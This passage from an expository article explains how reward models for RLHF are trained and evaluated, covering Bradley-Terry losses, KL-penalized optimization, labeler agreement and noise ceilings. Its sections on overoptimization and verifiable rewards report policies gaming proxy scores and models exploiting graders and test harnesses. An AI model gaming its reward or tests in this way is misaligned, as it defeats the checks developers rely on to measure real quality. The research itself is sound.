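# Reward model accuracy and overoptimization in training language models on human preferences

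## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgments of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but most people can pick the better of two results. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models around 2019. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to a wide range of written instructions. Most later work follows the method this paper used to train its model, InstructGPT. Labelers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

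A language model that has only been pretrained simply continues the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base received an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain and to list federal events. The stages described below turn such a model into one that answers the question and stops.

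Mathematically, the language model is a *policy* $\pi$. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training changes those probabilities.

### Demonstrations, choices and the reward model

Training on human preferences begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this and used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and researchers measure all later drift from it.

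People then compare answers. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers which of two summaries of the same post was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs. Choosing the better answer often takes less effort than writing one, and Stiennon and colleagues expected this advantage to grow on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labelers compared came from the supervised models, so the reward model learned mostly from the kind of answers the reference policy already gave.

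For example, in one of the Reddit posts, $x$, a young man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and the request for tips. Summary B says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Suppose a labeler picks A.

The *reward model* $r_\theta(x,y)$ is a second neural network, with parameters $\theta$, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from the supervised model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from match results:

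$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers A to B. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 (invented numbers), the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the labeler picks A is 0.69. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

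Fitting the reward model means choosing $\theta$ so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $D$ for the collection of all comparisons, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

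where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $D$. The labeler picked A, so this pair adds $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. Had the labeler picked B, it would have added $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17, and training would have pulled the two scores together much harder. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly move it.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention (for InstructGPT, the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations). The model also assumes that all labelers' choices reflect one shared score, with disagreement as random variation around it. If two groups of labelers had opposite but perfectly stable preferences, the loss would treat their disagreement as random. This is one reason why Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement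 Learning and Human Feedback*, treat a reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate representation of human values.

Reward models overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues found that even a single pass over their shuffled comparisons caused overfitting, which they fixed by processing all pairs from one prompt together. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward signals that lie between human feedback and automatic checks, still limits Bradley-Terry training to one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

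Researchers usually test a reward model by its *agreement rate*, or accuracy, which is the share of held-out answer pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer the labeler preferred. In the example, the pair counts as a match because A has the higher score and the labeler picked A. It would also count if A scored 0.41 and B scored 0.40. Agreement rates are typically between 65 and 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

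### Optimizing the policy against the score

There are two common ways to use a reward model to get higher-scoring answers. The simpler is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the language model's parameters. If the reference policy produced only summaries A and B, each half the time, and A scored higher, best-of-2 would return A three times out of four and best-of-4 fifteen times out of sixteen.

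The alternative is to change the policy itself through reinforcement learning, most often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update raises the probability of the words in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the others. This is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected score. PPO keeps each updated policy close to a recent version. The reward model stays frozen throughout, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, so its errors on the new kinds of answer that training produces are not corrected.

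Left alone, this procedure would pile all probability on whatever answer scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The measure of movement is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as $\pi$ favors answers that were rare under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The quantity to maximize, in the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, is then

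$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here the outer average runs over prompts, the inner one runs over answers that the policy writes, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose training moves the policy on the beach post from 50/50 to 80 percent A. The expected score rises from 0.80 to 1.04. The KL divergence is 0.19 nats, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is about 0.10 and the change still increases the objective. The best possible policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. In the example, it chooses A 83 percent of the time when $\beta = 0.5$, 54 percent when $\beta = 5$, and practically 100 percent when $\beta = 0.1$.

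PPO applies the penalty to each sampled answer, token by token, by subtracting $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ from the reward. At 80 percent A, the adjusted reward is 0.97 for A and 0.86 for B, although the raw scores were 1.2 and 0.4. B gets a bonus because the policy now produces it less often than the reference model does. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near the answers that the reward model saw in training, where the scores deserve some trust. The best coefficient is often small. *RLBFF* reports that 0.01 was the better of the two values tried in its reinforcement learning runs, though a coefficient means little without the scale of the scores.

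Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no KL penalty because $n$ determines how far the output distribution moves from the initial policy. When ties are negligible, its KL divergence from that policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for any reward model, which is about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Here, the measure is the learned reward model's score, called the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the score that represents true quality, which the proxy is meant to track.

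When people are the judges, researchers cannot observe the gold reward directly, and estimating it from new votes at every training step is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. The researchers used this gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies while recording both the proxy and gold scores. This design makes the gold reward easy to measure at any point, but it simplifies the human case in two ways. The gold model is a neural network of the same family as its proxies, and the higher-scoring answer is always marked as preferred, so the labels contain no noise.

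*Overoptimization* occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Both best-of-n sampling and PPO have reached this point under enough optimization pressure. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. An overfitted model does worse on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy improves at the proxy even on new prompts, and the problem is what the proxy measures.

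### Open-ended and checkable tasks

Training on preferences matters most where no better reward exists. A task is *checkable* when a program or a known solution can mark an answer right or wrong, as with arithmetic or code that must pass a test, and *open-ended* when only preference can rank the answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers classified about 57 percent of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18 percent as classification or question answering.

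Automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgment on open-ended tasks. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback.

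Tasks with checkable answers now have their own training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the output instead of a reward model. Models can game these rewards too, and Lambert's lecture mentions some that exploit graders and test harnesses. Checkable and open-ended tasks also overlap, since a summary contains facts that can be checked and working code can be unreadable. Still, on open-ended tasks the reward usually comes from a model trained to imitate human choices, and training passes its mistakes on to the policy.

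### Four possible limits on the gain

To test how much training on human preferences can improve open-ended answers, and what limits the improvement, researchers can hold the prompts and the reference policy fixed and measure the gain, defined as the highest gold reward the optimized policy reaches minus the gold reward of the reference policy. They use the highest reward because the final reward of a run that stops too early or too late would understate the gain possible with its reward model.

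In a 2023 talk that Lambert's lecture draws on, John Schulman separated three sources of error: a reward model that cannot fit the preferences, a reward model that overfits its training set, and a policy trained too hard against the reward model. Label noise is a possible fourth source. The table gives the experiment for each, with everything else held fixed.

| Suspected limit | What to improve | What should follow if the suspicion is right |
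|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Collect several votes on each of the same pairs | Peak gold reward rises with no change to the reward model's size |
| The reward model's own errors | Train a larger or better-designed reward model on the same labels | Peak gold reward rises, and the peak comes at a larger KL divergence |
| Too little preference data | Add pairs of the same kind and quality | Peak gold reward rises, and the policy can drift further before quality falls |
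| The optimizer | Change or retune the algorithm against the same frozen reward model | Peak gold reward rises, and not merely the proxy reward |

Gao and colleagues ran many of these experiments, varying reward-model size, data, policy size and KL penalty separately. The effects of label quantity and label quality overlap, because extra comparisons average out random label errors, so more labels can have the same effect as cleaner ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the same upper bound on the gain for clean and noisy labels; in its model, noise only lowers the constant in the guaranteed gain. Errors that all lean one way do not average out, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce them.

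Some errors clearly come from the reward model. When labelers made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues favored it only 62.6 percent of the time. The reward model favored length more than the evaluators did. In the same project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the agreement rate by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. This suggests that both data and model size limited accuracy at that scale. These results do not show whether such gains in accuracy lead to higher gold reward.

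The optimizer is easiest to judge in the synthetic setting, where a researcher can train the policy directly on the gold reward. If the policy reaches a much higher gold reward this way than it did with the proxy, the algorithm was not the main obstacle. This test is not possible with human judges, so researchers have to look at how the gold reward changes during training. A gold reward that is still rising when training ends suggests too little optimization. Once it has started to fall, optimizing harder against the same reward model cannot help, and a better algorithm would have to reach a higher gold reward by a different path.

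A null result can also mislead. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL divergence allowed between the policy and its reference. An experimenter who adds data while the policy stays very close to its reference would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that data was never the limit. Each change in the table therefore needs testing across a range of KL divergences.

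## How often reward models agree with people, and how often people agree with each other

A reward model cannot always match people's choices, because people sometimes disagree with each other. One person usually labels each test pair, and a second person would often have picked the other answer. Researchers therefore compare a reward model's accuracy with *labeler agreement*, the share of pairs on which two people pick the same answer.

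### Summaries and written instructions

Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their labels. They paid labelers to practice on a shared set of summaries, explained their own choices on some of them, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, labelers made the same choice as a researcher 77 percent of the time (±2 points), while two researchers agreed 73 percent of the time (±4). Across all training comparisons, two labelers agreed 72 percent of the time.

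Pairs were harder to judge when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers agreed on only about 65 percent of these pairs, compared with about 80 percent when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from the person who wrote the post.

The same paper compares its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model with labelers on four sets of summary pairs. One model wrote both summaries in each pair, so neither the reward model nor the labelers could score well just by recognizing the better model. The figures after ± are standard errors.

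| Source of the summaries | Two labelers agree | Reward model agrees with a labeler | Three or more labelers, voting, agree with another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B model trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
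| News articles, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

In every row, the reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler does, and the differences are smaller than the errors. A group of labelers does better than either, though the errors are large outside the first row. People and the reward model both do worst on summaries from the model already trained on human feedback.

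Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement over a much wider range of tasks. Labelers who supplied training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5). A second group, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time (±1.3).

The researchers also tested whether the reward model had learned preferences specific to the labelers it was trained on. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4 percent (±0.4) on labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent (±0.9) on the others, so about three points of accuracy did not carry over to new labelers.

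### Crowd workers and chat

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowd workers decide what counted as helpful. They spot-checked the workers' writing instead of their labels, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. When they later compared labels, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63 percent of pairs, which they describe as poor compared with the two OpenAI projects.

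That check covered about 320 pairs. The reward model agreed with the crowd workers more often than the researchers did, as expected, since it was trained on crowd workers' choices. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

Meta collected far more data for its chat model, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, mostly from conversations with several turns. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The reward model for helpfulness matched 63.2 percent of the choices in Meta's helpfulness test set, well below the figures for InstructGPT and for summaries.

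### Gains from larger models and more data

In the summarization project, accuracy rose by about 1.1 points per doubling of the data and 1.8 per doubling of the reward model's size, based on seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their own helpfulness data. It predicts 72 percent accuracy for a reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. From there, predicted accuracy changes with the logarithm of each quantity, with a weight of 0.015 on the data and 0.007 on the model's size. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point, close to the summarization project's figure, and doubling the model's size adds about 0.5, well below it.

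The formula does not generalize well, though. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries.

*Llama 2* reports the same trend but gives no formula. Larger reward models did better with the same data, and accuracy was still rising when Meta had used all its comparisons. In all three projects the returns look roughly logarithmic, so each further point of accuracy requires doubling the data, or a little less.

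### Why scores on different test sets cannot be compared

If the summarization trend held, going from 64,000 comparisons to 1.4 million would add about five points of accuracy, but Meta's reward model scored more than seven points lower than the summarization model. The test set explains much of this, because the same reward model did far better on other people's data. It scored 72.0 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 75.5 percent on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0 percent on a Stanford collection of preferences from online forums. Including Meta's own test set, the model's accuracy varied by almost 17 points depending on who collected the comparisons.

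A reward model's accuracy depends partly on how close the two answers are in quality. When Meta's annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with them 80.7 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 67.5 percent for "better", 60.9 percent for "slightly better" and 54.7 percent for "negligibly better" or unsure, which is barely above chance. Changing the mix of these pairs in the test set could therefore have produced almost any overall accuracy between 55 and 81 percent.

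Other projects left out some of the less clear-cut comparisons, for sensible reasons. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the crowd worker expressed the weakest possible preference. Stiennon and colleagues excluded pairs from their agreement calculation if either person was indifferent, and they selected their reward models on a validation set that contained only the more confident labels. Meta's 63.2 percent includes the kinds of pairs that these projects left out.

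Accuracy depends on the quality of the answers as well as the gap between their scores. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy is lower on pairs in which both answers have high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, they were rarer in the training data, and their scores tend to be close. A reward model's measured accuracy can therefore fall on a newer test set simply because the language model that writes the answers has improved.

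The benchmarks that developers used in 2025 differ even more. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first RewardBench. If a model prefers the good answer in each of the three comparisons 75 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it ranks that answer first 42 percent of the time. Depending on how its errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

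Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who collected Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data, reported that their reward models scored 82.4 percent on the RM-Bench benchmark and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels are based on objective correctness, so disagreement among people doesn't limit the score, and better models could in principle reach 100 percent. On InstructGPT's comparisons, 73.7 percent would be slightly higher than the rate at which a second labeler agrees with the first.

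### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement rate any predictor could reach with labels from people who disagree. Labeler agreement determines only a range for this ceiling.

Take one pair of answers and let $q$ be the share of all possible annotators who would choose the more popular one, so that $q$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Let $d = q - \tfrac12$, which measures how lopsided the split is. Two annotators who judge independently agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one. The probability of this is

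$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2d^2$$

The best possible predictor always picks the popular answer, and it matches a random annotator with probability $q = \tfrac12 + d$. Averaging over the test set gives labeler agreement $A$ and the ceiling $B$:

$$A = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2], \qquad B = \tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}[d]$$

Since $d$ is never more than one half, $2d^2$ is never more than $d$, and so $A$ cannot exceed $B$. In the other direction, the average of $d$ cannot exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which equals $\sqrt{(A-\tfrac12)/2}$. Together:

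$$A \;\le\; B \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{A-\tfrac12}{2}}$$

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the ceiling on reward model accuracy between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. For a second group of labelers, who agreed 77.3 percent of the time, the ceiling would be between 77.3 and 86.9 percent.

For a given rate of agreement between labelers, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The ceiling is lowest when people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. If 45.2 percent of InstructGPT's pairs were unanimous and the other 54.8 percent were split 50-50, two labelers would agree 72.6 percent of the time. The best predictor would also match 72.6 percent of labels, because it would get every unanimous pair right and half of the rest. The ceiling is highest when every pair divides people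 in the same proportion. If 83.6 percent of labelers preferred the popular answer on every pair, two labelers would again agree 72.6 percent of the time, but a predictor that always chose the popular answer would match 83.6 percent of labels. Real data lie somewhere between these extremes. If every split from 50-50 to unanimous were equally common, two people would agree on 66.7 percent of pairs and the best predictor would match 75 percent of labels.

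A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If eight of ten labelers prefer answer A, a model that scores A higher matches a random labeler 80 percent of the time. Two labelers drawn at random (with replacement) match each other only 68 percent of the time, because either one may be a dissenter. Bai and colleagues report such a case on Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their reward models scored 86 percent, while the average human score, measured by another group, was 75 percent.

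The derivation assumes that both annotators come from the same pool as the people who labeled the test set, but Anthropic's 63 percent measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers. If it measured agreement within one pool, the ceiling would lie between 63 and 75.5 percent. The lower limit still holds, since a researcher is one possible predictor of a crowd worker's choice. The upper limit fails because the members of each group could all agree with each other while the two groups differed on 37 percent of the pairs, and a reward model could then match the crowd workers every time.

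A simulation can show how label noise limits a reward model's measured accuracy, because the true scores are known. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels with random variation, 33.6 percent differed from the labels they would have gotten by always preferring the higher-scoring answer. A scorer with exactly the true scores would therefore match only 66.4 percent of the sampled labels. That is near the bottom of the 65 to 75 percent range typical of published reward models, so the scorer could look mediocre. By the same formulas, two simulated labelers would agree with each other between 55.4 and 66.4 percent of the time.

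### Where real disagreement falls in the range

Votes by several people help to locate the ceiling. If disputed pairs were all coin flips, a majority vote would predict the next person's choice no better than a single vote would, because a group has no more information about a coin than an individual. If every pair had a moderately lopsided split, the majority would usually find the popular answer and would predict much better. For a majority of three, the agreement with a fourth annotator lies between $A$ and

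$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac32\left(A-\tfrac12\right) - \left(A-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

with the lower value for coin flips and the upper value for evenly spread disagreement.

Stiennon and colleagues ran this kind of test on part of their training data. One labeler agreed with a researcher 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with a researcher 77 percent of the time. With $A$ at 72 percent, the formula gives a range of 72 to 78.2 percent, so 77 percent is near the upper end. In the first row of the table above, the figure for groups of three or more is 74.4 percent, which is the top of the 68.6 to 74.4 percent range that the formula gives for exactly three. In the second row, 73.1 percent is near the middle of the range of 70.8 to 76.9 percent.

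These comparisons are rough because researchers are not equivalent to randomly chosen labelers, some of the groups had more than three members, and the standard errors are several points. Still, the comparisons are evidence against the assumption that people either all agree or choose at random. For summaries, at least, the ceiling is probably in the upper half of its range. On the pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it cannot be much below 74.4 percent, because a group of labelers reached that figure.

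Agreement also varies by task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, four people annotated each pair, and the researchers compared each person's choice with the others'. The agreement rate was 67.0 percent overall and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across the eleven task categories, so a single ceiling for "chat" or "instructions" would hide a spread of about 15 points.

### Careless mistakes, differences of taste and unclear tasks

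The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is the same whether labelers disagree by mistake or because they want different things. If every pair had a right answer and InstructGPT's labelers missed it at random 16.4 percent of the time, two labelers would agree 72.6 percent of the time and the ceiling would be 83.6 percent. Both figures would be the same if nobody made mistakes but, on every pair, 16.4 percent of labelers sincerely preferred the response that the rest did not. The difference matters for training, because with enough votes the reward model learns what everyone wanted in the first case, but only what most people wanted in the second.

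Some disagreement between labelers probably comes from mistakes. Crowd workers in the Anthropic project often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although they could have found this out by clicking and the instructions said that lying is not helpful. Researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time in general, but about 95 percent of the time on pairs they had discussed. This suggests that most of their disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked, though some of the increase may reflect people giving way in conversation. Strangers would probably agree less often than 95 percent, because these researchers were colleagues who had written the labeling instructions together.

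An example from the same project shows labelers disagreeing over a matter of taste. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother, might break down in front of her future mother-in-law, and cannot get her bridal party together. One summary covers the dress and the bridal party but claims that she has doubts about trying dresses on, which she never quite says. The other says only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. They could split this way without anyone being careless, because they had to weigh coverage against accuracy and the instructions set no fixed weights for the two.

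Screening annotators removes some carelessness but leaves much of the disagreement. *HREF* recruited native English speakers on Prolific who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99 percent. Candidates also had to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Fifty people took the test and 16 joined the project, and agreement among those 16 was still 67.0 percent.

Labelers also disagree because some tasks are unclear, and even careful people with the same tastes can guess differently about what a prompt's writer meant. InstructGPT's labelers had to infer what the writer wanted from a short prompt, and the researchers asked them to skip prompts that were too vague.

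High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. If all the crowd workers preferred the answer with a dead link, they would agree perfectly, the noise ceiling would be 100 percent, and a reward model that reached it would reward dead links every time. Agreement rates can reveal only the errors that labelers don't share. The 77.3 percent agreement among InstructGPT's unscreened labelers may therefore mean that they were more careful, or that they relied on the same shortcuts.

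### Models that represent disagreement

The standard reward model cannot represent why people disagree. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a substantial share of comparisons in recent data sets with several annotators, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, receive split votes. Developers usually reduce these to one majority label, so a 3-2 vote and a 5-0 vote look the same in training. Developers could train on the vote shares instead, but the Bradley-Terry model can represent a split only by moving the two scores closer together. A pair of equally dull answers and a pair of answers that people either love or hate would both get a gap near zero.

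Fang and colleagues give each answer an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, which is larger when people differ more about it. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices between pairs are not enough to fit this model, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add two coarse labels per answer, recording whether its quality passes a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores that correspond to the probabilities of passing, then $s = (\tau_2 - \tau_1)/(z_1 - z_2)$ and $r = \tau_1 + s z_1$.

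With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84 percent of people place an answer above the first and 50 percent place it above the second, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69 percent place it above the first and 50 percent above the second, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer only one number, so it cannot also represent the spread. Fang and colleagues report that their model consistently beat the alternatives they tried on four data sets with divided votes. In those experiments, however, other reward models or language models supplied the threshold labels, so the estimated spread depends partly on machine judgment, not only on human disagreement.

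Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead treat noise as a property of the prompt. Their method is a form of direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They divide the difference between two responses' scores by a scale that varies by prompt, so the same difference predicts a choice closer to 50-50 when the prompt is noisy.

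Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of answers, and one comparison is not enough to estimate the noise scale, so they fit one function for all prompts. They warn that the result may combine annotators' uncertainty, task difficulty, unclear instructions and errors in their own models, with no way to separate them. They also show that two prompts can get different scales solely because answer length varies more for one than for the other. Developers who want to know how much of the disagreement comes from taste will have to collect repeated votes on the same pair, and preferably record who cast them.

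### Whether to train on disputed pairs

If disputed labels are so noisy, the obvious remedy is to discard them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on pairs of summaries compared by many people. Annotators split evenly on some pairs, with eleven votes for each summary, and agreed unanimously on others. The paper compares the pairs to imitations of the Mona Lisa, where everyone prefers a careful copy to a crude one but people disagree about two similar copies.

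The reward model trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate, and the one trained on a mix of agreement levels was more accurate than the one trained only on high-agreement pairs. A plausible explanation is that the label on an evenly split pair contains almost no information about which response people prefer, while a unanimous pair usually involves an obvious defect, so a model trained only on unanimous pairs learns little about smaller defects. The pairs it must eventually rank come from one well-trained policy and mostly differ in small ways.

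Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that leaving them out made the reward model worse. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others did not help either. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences but did not report how this affected the results.

*Llama 2* offers a middle course, which keeps every pair but uses the annotator's stated strength of preference. The loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

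$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is large when one response was rated significantly better than the other and small when the two were rated nearly equal, so the model has to separate the scores further in clear cases. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on the pairs that were easier to separate, where the labels were most reliable. The disputed pairs remained hard.

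### How much of the shortfall better reward models could remove

InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4 percent of its labelers' choices. Because labelers disagree with each other, no reward model can match every choice without knowing which labeler made it. The highest accuracy a model could reach without that information is between 72.6 and 83.6 percent, so InstructGPT's reward model had between 0.2 and 11.2 points left to gain. Disagreement among labelers therefore accounts for at least 59 percent of the gap between its accuracy and 100 percent, or 16.4 of the 27.6 points.

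The range is narrower for summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model because the votes of several labelers raise its lower end. The reward model scored 70.8 percent, 29.2 points short of perfect agreement, and the ceiling is between about 74.4 and 80.5 percent. That leaves 3.6 to 9.7 points to gain, though sampling errors could shift either end by a couple of points. This evidence suggests that between about an eighth and a third of the shortfall was due to the reward model.

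Some of that remaining error clearly comes from the model and not the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs where the better summary was obvious by construction. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58.4 percent of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, a smaller model preferred the human-written summary to the same summary with "What should I do?" added at the end in only 34.3 percent of cases, compared with 74.5 percent for the larger model. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness model likewise misranked 19.3 percent of the pairs in which annotators had rated one response significantly better, and Meta notes that annotators agree more on such pairs than on close ones.

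Scoring a reward model against the majority vote of several people, instead of one person's vote, can also raise its measured accuracy without any change to the model. If InstructGPT's labelers disagreed at the same rate on every pair, a perfect reward model would match 83.6 percent of single votes and 92.8 percent of three-person majority votes. If they instead chose at random on some pairs and always agreed on the rest, it would match 72.6 percent of either kind of vote.

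Removing the reward model's own share of the error with data alone would take many more comparisons. If accuracy rises 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, gaining 3.6 points on the summaries would take about ten times as many comparisons, and gaining 9.7 points about 450 times as many. The actual numbers would be higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy nears the ceiling.

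## What an agreement rate implies for the quality gained

A reward model matters mainly for the results developers get when they select outputs by its scores or train on them. A simple statistical model converts an agreement rate into an expected gain in gold reward. This estimate leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, but it gives a baseline for interpreting the experiments.

### Gold reward plus independent noise

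Suppose that the reference policy's answers to a prompt have gold rewards $X$ that follow a normal distribution. The reward model's score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $Z$ is a normally distributed error that is independent of $X$. With both averages set to zero, answers with proxy score $\hat x$ have an average gold reward of

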